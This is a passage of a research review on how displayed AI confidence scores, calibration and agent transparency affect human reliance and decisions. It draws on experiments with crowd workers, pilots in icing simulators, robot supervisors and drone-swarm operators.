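A low score is therefore a reason for people to prefer their own answer only if they are more accurate than the AI on cases with that score, or have some other clue about which answer is right. They need information that the AI lacks and that helps in the cases where the AI is weak, such as a payments operator's knowledge that a backup is running.

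Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the AI by telling them that it had not seen the person's marital status. This made no significant difference to the workers' final accuracy. But the AI without that fact was almost as accurate as the full version (83% against 84% on a separate test), so the workers gained little from having it. The experiment also had only nine people in each of the eight combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

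In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of task with 94 people and an AI that was right on 15 of 20 cases. People who saw the AI's confidence accepted fewer of its wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The score seems to have made them more cautious about the AI's answers in general.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results, is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation. It compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It did worse by 0.54 when the AI was the stronger of the two, but better by 0.46 when the person was. These averages cover many kinds of AI assistance, so they do not estimate the effect of a confidence display. However,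 they suggest that an operator with little independent knowledge will often make a strong system's results worse.

People may also fail to use the information in confidence figures. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten difficult visual puzzles each, six of which the AI answered correctly. People without AI help got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer with its probability for every option got 60.5% right, not significantly more than those who saw the answer alone or with an explanation.

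After the experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated how a simple rule would have performed on the same data. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time. They didn't test the rule on a separate group, so its advantage may be smaller on new puzzles. Still, the result suggests that designers can sometimes gain more by using a confidence figure to decide which cases reach a person than by displaying it.

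Displayed confidence sometimes raises people's accuracy. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to identify objects in 192 blurred or distorted images each, with help from one of three image classifiers. Some saw only the classifier's top choice, while others saw all 16 options shaded in green, darker for higher confidence. With the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, the shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. It made no significant difference with the middle classifier and lowered the odds by 23% with the worst.

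The least accurate classifier also had the most poorly calibrated confidence. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the poor calibration misled people, but they could not separate its effect from the effect of low accuracy. The shading also revealed the classifier's second and third choices, so the displays differed in more than confidence.

### Confidence that points to the right choice

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, kept the AI's accuracy fixed and varied whether its confidence fitted each answer. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. The AI was a script that got ten puzzles right and labelled each answer as high, medium or low confidence. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

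On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, the label was mismatched, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On five, the label was medium. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) but by only 2 on the mismatched ones (0 to 4).

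Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of mistake. Automation bias is the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice to how often they kept it. Conservatism bias applies to people who began with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, and is the ratio of how often they ended up wrong to how often they ended up right. For both, a value of 1 means the mistake was as common as the good decision, and lower is better.

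| Puzzles | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Usefulness rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Mismatched | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

The largest effect was on correct advice given with low confidence, which people rejected far more often than they accepted. They were less easily persuaded to abandon a correct answer, even by highly confident advice. They also rated confident advice as more useful, and the level of confidence mattered more to them than whether it was justified.

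Fregosi and colleagues call the matched labels "calibrated", but not in the usual sense. They set the labels puzzle by puzzle, so with matched labels it was always right to accept a recommendation marked high and reject one marked low. Scores that are calibrated in the usual sense don't guarantee this. Agent C in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated, but if a designer labelled its 90% scores "high" and its 70% scores "low", eight of its 20 recommendations would count as mismatched, because one high-confidence answer was wrong and seven low-confidence answers were right.

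This is why the matched and mismatched rows in the table nearly repeat the rows for high and low confidence. When the advice is wrong, "matched" means "low confidence". The experiment shows convincingly that people follow the label, and that this helps them when the label is right and hurts them when it is wrong. The 18-point difference is between labels that never mislead and labels that always do, so it is not an estimate of what a designer would gain by calibrating a real system.

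The experiment also did not test whether the labels were better than no labels, because every participant saw them. The matched and mismatched conditions used different puzzles, shown to everyone in the same order, so the puzzles' difficulty could explain some of the difference in results. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend random order and probabilistic calibration for future studies.

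### Overconfident and underconfident scores

A more realistic fault is a score that is too high or too low on average. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 126 people who had to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did ten tasks to get to know the AI and then 30 more, all without learning the right answers.

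| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Shifting the AI's confidence scores by ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit of its advice. People who worked with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong answers, and those with the underconfident one rejected more right answers. Only about a quarter of these participants noticed anything wrong with the scores, and most believed the scores were about right. All three groups trusted the AI about equally.

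In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 participants at the outset whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the right answers during the ten introductory tasks. About three quarters of those with a biased AI now recognized the bias, but their accuracy hardly improved over the first experiment. The gain was 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, neither significantly different from the earlier gains.

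After the warning about overconfidence, people accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. Adoption fell from 70% to 46%, well below the 57% in the first experiment's well-calibrated group. People had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. The warning may have contributed to this, because its example described an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. An operator would probably do better with a corrected figure than with a general warning that the figure is too high.

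### Learning to reinterpret a biased score

Practice with feedback can achieve more than a warning. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, then an AI's verdict on which color had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out, 50 times in a row. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time.

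| Version of the score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence, but they had much more trouble with the reversed score. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in the reversed-score group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. A reversed score carries as much information as the standard one, but many people never learned how to use it. This matters for language-model agents because training made one agent's token-based confidence slightly worse than guessing.

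Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability that the person believes, then:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to the surprise, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus v, the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. On average, people began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65% and a stated 90% to mean about 89%. If the AI then gives a wrong answer at 90% and the learning rate is 0.1, b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49, and the person will take the next stated 90% to mean about 83%. To learn the reversed score, a person needs a w below zero. In people who failed to learn it, w stopped close to zero,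 which means they had begun to ignore the score.

Li and Steyvers's participants had unusually good conditions for learning. The scores of right and wrong answers differed so much that a perfect observer would have judged 97% of the answers correctly, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. If the scores separated right from wrong answers as poorly as those of the coding agents in the audits, a person would need far more cases to tell a biased score from bad luck. The participants also learned the outcome every time, whereas operators often do not.

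This also helps to explain why feedback helped the people who judged city photographs so little. They had ten cases to learn from. In the dot experiment, participants who saw an overconfident AI were right only 55% of the time over their first ten cases. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the discouraging average result in the meta-analysis of human-AI combinations reflects too little attention to human learning.

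### The person's own confidence

Whether people take advice depends on how sure they are of their own answer as well as on how sure the AI appears. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers conflicted, each additional point of confidence lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. In *Why not both?* (2023), people's own confidence had a much clearer statistical effect on how much they relied on the model than the model's confidence did.

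This is sensible behavior if people know when they are right, but often they do not. Ma and colleagues found that people with poorly calibrated confidence in themselves made more mistakes of both kinds, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. They therefore tried to calibrate the person instead of the machine. In a test with 241 people and no AI, they compared three exercises:

- giving reasons why one's answer might be wrong
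- betting coins on each answer
- seeing the right answers, together with a chart of one's own confidence against one's accuracy

All three raised accuracy, but only the first and third improved calibration. People found arguing against themselves mentally demanding, so Ma and colleagues chose the feedback exercise for their final experiment.

In that experiment, 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Those who had done the exercise rejected correct advice less often than the comparison group did, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's, while the comparison group's were not.

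The evidence that the people who did the exercise used the AI better is weaker than it first appears. They already got 78% of answers right before seeing any advice, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they ended up with the right answer no more often than the comparison group did. The exercise also gave them extra practice with the right answers, and it seems to have made them better at the task itself. That is useful, but it does not show that well-calibrated people benefit more from a confidence display.

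Seeing a machine's confidence can also change a person's own. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) describes research on "confidence alignment", in which people's confidence moves toward that of their partners, whether human or AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a small effect of this kind. People rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference. This is another reason for a system to ask for the operator's opinion before showing its own confidence.

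High confidence may make people less likely to accept a conclusion they dislike. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people rated statements after an AI had judged each one truthful or deceptive. With the less accurate of two AIs, people's ratings differed from its judgments by an average of 6 points when it was undecided, 23 when it was very confident that a statement was truthful, and 40 when it was very confident that a statement was deceptive. Part of this increase may be mechanical, because people who stay near the middle of a scale are further from an extreme judgment than from a moderate one. That does not readily explain why the difference was larger for "deceptive" judgments than for "truthful" ones.

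### Numbers, labels and wording

Even with a good confidence figure, a designer must choose how to present it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared decimal numbers with traffic lights. In the study, 104 people, about half of them students, played customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies. It ranked the right reply first for eight emails and second for the other two.

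On one of those two emails, the AI gave its first choice, which was wrong, a score of 0.50 and the right reply 0.24. The traffic lights showed yellow for the first and red for the second. With the numbers, 51 of 53 people chose correctly, compared with 43 of 51 with the lights, possibly because the red light put people off the right reply. On the other email, the wrong reply scored 0.57 and the right one 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Here 45 of 51 people chose correctly with the lights, compared with 35 of 53 with the numbers. Because both lights were the same color, people had to decide for themselves, whereas the numbers still made the wrong reply look better.

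Neither format was better overall, and reported mental workload did not differ significantly. Two emails are too few to establish a rule, and there was an unexplained difference on an email that the AI got right. But the example shows how much the position of a cut-off can matter, since a label can exaggerate a difference that crosses the cut-off and hide one that does not. The amount of detail may also matter. *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) concluded that a moderate amount of information about uncertainty best supported appropriate reliance.

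Many language-model systems display no confidence figure, so people infer the system's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the models' confidence is lost this way. In their main experiments, 301 people read answers, most with an explanation, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

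The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These models are old, but the problem does not depend on their accuracy. If a model writes in the same assured tone whatever its internal confidence, readers cannot tell when it is less confident.

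Readers did respond to explicit wording, giving the lowest probabilities of being correct to answers that began with "I am not sure", higher ones to those with "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to those with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence, then selected the responses in which the phrase happened to match it. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the ordinary explanations.

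The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were still no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like the workers who judged incomes, most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they had good reason to doubt. Hedged wording can also reduce reliance on right and wrong answers alike. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), earlier research found that it lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without improving accuracy.

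*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, with no significant result in 23 of them. The review is not specific to AI, but it gives designers little reason to hide a system's uncertainty to keep users' trust.

### From short online tasks to an operator's work

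When researchers assign people to displays at random and keep the AI's answers the same, a difference in behavior must come from the display or from chance. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that people act on displayed confidence and that most do not notice a moderate bias in it. It is much harder to estimate from these experiments how much displayed confidence would change an operator's decisions at work.

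These experiments may underestimate how useful a good score is to an operator who can investigate, because participants usually could choose only between their own answer and the AI's. When the score is low, a crowd worker may fall back on a guess, but a payments operator can check the logs. Investigating takes time, however, which few of these experiments account for. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low AI confidence reduced agreement with the system and made diagnosis take longer.

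The AIs in these experiments were also wrong unusually often, typically on 25% to 50% of cases, because researchers need errors to study. Participants in the dot experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in a median of nine minutes. An operator whose agent is right 95% of the time would need 500 recommendations to see that many, and would have to learn how each one turned out. The operator might stop looking at the score over that many recommendations, and an experiment with 20 or 40 cases cannot detect this.

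Paying participants a few cents per answer does not reproduce the pressure of a decision that might destroy data, and Li and colleagues expect people to behave more conservatively in high-risk work. Most participants were not experts in the task, so the experiments provide little evidence about operators who know their own system well and are the most likely to have the independent knowledge needed to respond to a low score. The decisions also did not affect one another. A restart changes the state of the database and what the agents will do afterwards, so the operator has to follow a situation as it develops, as participants do in simulations with pilots and robot supervisors.

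## Simulations with pilots and supervisors of robots

In simulators, people land aircraft in icy weather, guide robots past hidden craters or direct hundreds of drones. The situation keeps changing while they read the display, and they often have other tasks to do at the same time. Confidence figures clearly affect what people do in these settings. In one experiment, pilots who saw a regularly updated figure stalled less often.

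### A confidence trend for pilots in icing conditions

Ice can change how an aircraft handles before the crew understands what is wrong. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe an extreme case, the crash of an ATR 72 airliner at Roselawn, Indiana. The flight data recorder stored 96 measurements, including the positions of the control surfaces that roll the plane, and investigators later relied on them to find the cause. The crew had none of this information in a form they could have used in flight.

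A decision aid can interpret such measurements for the crew, but it can be wrong. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* describes a test of an icing aid with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a display that gave commands. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The payments operator's "Restart the main database" is also a command, so a mistake behind it could do similar harm.

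*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether pilots would use an icing aid better if they could see how confident it was at each moment. The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw a continually updated "confidence trend display", which showed the aid's current confidence and its confidence over time, as Taylor explains in a presentation on trust calibration.

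The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who starts with the wrong one has to reverse it quickly. A drop in the aid's confidence would give the pilot a reason to doubt the diagnosis at the same time as the aircraft's behavior did.

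Confidence often fails to improve the decisions of crowd workers. It may have helped these instructor pilots because they know a great deal about flying, could feel how the aircraft responded, and could try something else. The group that knew only the aid's overall reliability had the equivalent of Agent A's constant 80%.

The experiment shows that a changing confidence figure can be better than a fixed one. It doesn't show that the figure is better than fuller information, because neither group saw the aid's reasons. It also can't separate the value of the current figure from that of its history, since the same pilots saw both. For agents built on language models, the history might even be harmful, because in the audit by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's confidence fell about as much during successful attempts as during failed ones.

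A designer could also show confidence only when the operator seems to need it. Taylor cites a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada, in which people calibrated their trust better when prompted to reconsider it. They recommend showing such prompts only when trust clearly needs correcting. This would take less of the operator's attention, but the system would have to infer from the operator's behavior when they trusted it too much or too little.

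A simpler task shows how hard it can be to tell whether people are following a confidence figure too closely. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students search simulated radar images for a hidden target. Each image appeared for one second, and then an aid gave a 75%, 50% or 25% chance that it contained a target. These figures were exactly calibrated. Among low-quality images with no target, participants reported one in 81% of those marked 75%, 41% of those marked 25%, and 57% of those shown without the aid.

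Spain and Bliss see this as a form of automation bias, in which people relied on the aid's output instead of examining the evidence. But some of the increase is sensible, because a searcher with an unclear image should be more willing to report a target when targets are more common. Only six of every 24 images marked 75% were empty, compared with 18 of every 24 marked 25%, so the rates come to about five false alarms in the 75% group and seven in the 25% group. A higher false alarm rate does not by itself prove that the figure made people's decisions worse.

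The aid's reputation also affected how people interpreted its confidence. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that the same aid was obsolete. When image quality was low and the aid stated 50% confidence, students who were told it was advanced reported a target in an average of 15.7 of 24 images, compared with 12.8 for those told it was obsolete. An operator may likewise give more weight to a stated confidence of 82% from a new, expensive agent than from an old one, even if both are equally well calibrated.

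### Robots that report their own chances

The icing aid's confidence changed during the flight, but a robot can also use simulated trips to estimate its chances of success before it sets off, producing a machine self-confidence score. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether this score helps a person decide when to let the robot drive.

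In one experiment, 155 people were recruited online to guide a simulated robot across a map that stayed dark until the robot explored it. Hitting a crater ended the task immediately, and debris could push the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the task. In some tasks, they first saw a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." Confidence was reported on a five-label scale from "very bad" to "very good".

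The payment rules gave participants a reason to use the forecast. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort, and 0.1 for each manual move. Thirty manual moves therefore lost them as many points as aborting. If they chose only between automatic driving and aborting, aborting was better on average when the robot's chance of success was below 40%, because aborting left 2 points and a success left 5. The labels did not show this cut-off, so participants had to guess whether a "bad" forecast meant a chance below 40%.

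Conlon and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see either informed reports, which came from the robot's simulations, or random reports, which the computer picked without regard to the task. Every participant also did some tasks with no report. Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none, and the effect was moderate. But people also aborted more often when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably abandoned tasks rather than successful trips. The statistical test treated 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did several, so the result looks more certain than it is.

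Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their test of task outcomes, so the comparison with no report cannot separate the benefit of the forecast's information from the benefit of being reminded that the robot might fail. Across all the reports, including the random ones, people did more of the driving themselves when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better, and they tended to do so whether or not the report was accurate. Someone who saw a random "very good" before a dangerous trip would have been inclined to leave the robot in control.

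Another part of the design shows how a properly calculated forecast can still be wrong. Some participants had a robot that drove well, while others had one that chose about half of its moves at random. According to the published method, the simulations behind the forecast used the good driving plan. If they did so for both kinds of robot, the informed reports were too optimistic about the bad driver. The payments agents could make a similar mistake if they forecast the result of a restart and assumed that every command would run as planned.

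People reported much more trust in the robot that drove well. Informed reports raised trust only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant, although they clearly changed who drove. Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire measured trust in the robot's driving rather than in its ability to assess itself.

They also cite Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis, in which self-confidence reports improved both trust and performance when people supervised a robot, but describe those results as promising but preliminary. Both studies concern forecasts made in advance. Conlon and colleagues warn that in a longer or more complex task, such a forecast can quickly become outdated and lead a person to push the robot beyond its abilities.

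### Current actions, reasons and projected outcomes

A confidence trend or a robot's forecast doesn't explain what the machine is trying to do or why. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which covers all of this. Situation awareness means noticing what is relevant in one's surroundings, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen. The model sorts what an operator needs to know about an agent into three levels that match these steps. The payments example shows how each level adds to the one before.

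| Level | What the display adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and plans | Agent 2 plans to restart the main database to restore payments |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the plan | The database has stopped answering, but the network is working |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | Payments should resume within two minutes, with 82% confidence |

A summary confidence metric belongs to level 3. The payments screen shows the proposed restart, which is part of level 1, and the 82%, which is part of level 3, but none of the reasoning at level 2.

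Several experiments asked people to manage unmanned vehicles using displays with different levels of transparency. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), an agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. Participants did eight missions at each level of transparency. The agent was wrong on three of the eight because its recommendation did not reflect outside information, such as what the commander intended. This gave operators a good opportunity to help, because they had to consider that information themselves. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

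Showing operators an agent's uncertainty has had mixed effects. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which transparency made decisions more accurate and raised usability and trust, but showing uncertainty may have lowered usability and trust. Lower trust may be the correct response when an agent is unsure of a plan, so only the quality of the decisions can show whether the display helped.

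The benefits are also less clear when people only watch the robot. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw the robot's current status, another also saw its reasoning, and a third saw the reasoning together with projected outcomes and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered questions about the situation. Trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw status and reasoning without projections.

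These experiments cannot isolate the value of each kind of information because the levels are cumulative. Anyone who saw a projected outcome also saw the reasoning, so nobody tested whether the projection would have worked just as well without the reasoning. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields and found the same cumulative approach in all of them.

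Their review found that transparency generally improved awareness and performance when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Only two experiments found that it increased workload. But the results varied by task and type of agent, and 12 of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the work. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people. None of the experiments tested the full model of observability, predictability and directability proposed by Johnson and colleagues.

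Research with nuclear plant operators gives a reason for caution about autonomous agents in particular. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, by Skraaning and Jamieson, describes three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale simulators. In the first two, the displays showed what individual automatic components were doing, next to the equipment they controlled. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews responded to faults faster, noticed more deviations and found the work less demanding.

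In the third experiment, a single automated agent ran plant procedures, and separate displays showed what it had done and was doing. Crews with these displays met their goals no more often than crews without them, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks, possibly because watching the agent took attention away from the plant. But the automation and the tasks also changed between the component displays and the agent displays, so the difference may have other causes. The payments operator could have a similar problem if following a detailed view of five agents left no time to look at the payments.

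Results remain inconsistent in recent experiments. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), greater transparency made people's use of an aid for planning unmanned vehicle missions more accurate and reduced their decision time and workload. Feedback meant to correct their trust did not make their use of the aid more accurate. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. Facts alone may leave the operator with too much to work out.

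*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* shows how transparency could make an operator less careful. Participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with help from an imperfect aid. They could pay to check its advice with a calculator. People with the more transparent display checked less, but their decisions were no more accurate. Checking less can save money if accuracy stays the same, but it is dangerous if people stop checking because the display looks informative and the aid later becomes less reliable.

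*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in earlier research, transparency typically helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. However, some studies found no benefit, and others found that people used advice less accurately because they became more inclined to agree with it. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* gives even less support for a general benefit. It combined the task-performance results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still affect performance, since ten studies with different tasks and displays give only an imprecise estimate of the average effect, and a display could help in one kind of work and harm in another.

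### One operator and many machines

With more machines to supervise, an operator has less time to read reasons and a greater need for some kind of summary. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a quantity called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can manage. It depends on how long a robot can safely run without attention (neglect time) and how long the operator needs to deal with it (interaction time):

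fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot can run unattended for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator could in principle manage five. But robots also have to wait while the operator deals with another one, notices the next problem and works out what has happened. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which accounting for these delays reduced the manageable number by 36% to 67%, which would leave this operator with two or three robots.

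A good summary could shorten the delays by showing which machine needs attention. Bahodi and colleagues had novices monitor three or six simulated robots that sometimes left their planned routes. In half of the conditions, the list of robots displayed a warning when one went off course. In the others, people had to notice it on the map. Participants were more likely to fixate on the alerts when the display showed them explicitly. This helps if the alerts cover every problem, but it could also make people slower to notice one that triggers no warning. An alert or a falling confidence figure is also of little use if it appears after the robot can no longer recover.

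*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) studied summaries on a much larger scale. One operator supervised four collectives of 200 simulated drones each, which behaved somewhat like bees looking for a new hive. The drones searched an urban area for sites, returned to a central hub to report each site's value, and gradually settled on one. The hub then moved to the chosen site and began another search. The operator had to help each collective pick the best site within 500 meters, twice in a row.

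Roundtree and colleagues compared a traditional view, which showed individual drones, with an abstract view, which showed each collective as a whole. People and drones performed better together with the abstract view. It also reduced the effect of individual differences, so operators with different abilities performed about equally well. Watching 800 separate drones would give an operator more data, but much of it would not help with choosing a site.

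This is good evidence for summarizing a large group, but not for reducing it to one number. The operator still had to see where the hubs and possible sites were, how good the sites were and how each collective's decision was progressing. One of the operator's tasks was to stop two collectives from moving to the same site. If two did, the one that arrived second had to return to its old location. A separate agreement score for each collective would have been high if both had settled firmly on the same site, even though one of the moves was about to fail.

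Agreement also means something different in such a collective than in a panel of AI models answering a question. The drones' algorithm was designed to detect when 30% of a collective had identified the most valuable site, and growing support for a site pushed the collective toward moving there. Displaying that support would therefore help an operator predict the collective's next move, even if the site was a poor choice. Agreement among the payments agents similarly predicts what they will propose.

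Whether an abstract view is better depends on the task. According to Roundtree and colleagues, earlier studies found that abstract views led to worse results when operators had to steer a swarm to a place or keep it away from one. Abstract views worked as well or better when operators had to recognize the structure of a group or when the communication link was unreliable. Roundtree and colleagues also describe a study in which a delay in the link made a swarm harder to control, but operators who saw where each member would be 20 seconds later did as well as operators with no delay. That display helped operators predict the swarm's movement without a confidence score.

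In Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, "consensus" means agreement between the operator and the automated planner about when to consider a new plan, not agreement among the vehicles. The operator supervised a network of different unmanned vehicles that divided tasks among themselves, while the planner prompted the operator to look at new schedules. Cummings and colleagues compared three rates of replanning.

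Frequent replanning could overload operators and reduce the performance of the whole system. Operators who ignored the prompts and demanded rapid new plans of their own increased their workload and kept the network from working at full capacity. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better. The study did not randomly assign people to cooperate, so the same skills could have made them both more cooperative and more effective.

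The result concerns when an operator should consider a new plan, not whether to adopt it. For the payments operator, a screen that updates its recommendation every few seconds could be harmful even if each update is slightly better than the last, because the operator might spend the whole outage comparing proposals. A confidence trend has a similar problem if every small movement prompts another review.

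### A probability with and without reasons

Few experiments directly compare a single figure with the same figure plus an explanation. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues made this comparison in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, with 12 airline pilots at a simulated NASA ground station. The pilots acted as dispatchers who had to find new landing sites for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. An automated planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft, based on factors such as weather, runway length, crosswind and the number of people living under the approach path.

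Each pilot used three versions of the display, in two scenarios each. One version showed only the recommendation and basic facts about the landing site. Another added the probability of completing the approach and landing on the first attempt, for example 55%. A third also explained the factors behind the probability. In every version, pilots could open the underlying weather reports and approach charts.

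The best option had a success probability of 80% to 100% for half of the aircraft and 40% to 65% for the others. The planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best.

| Pilots' behavior | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored other options, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Explored other options, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
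| Accepted every recommendation, low-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 pilots | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Accepted every recommendation, high-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 pilots | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

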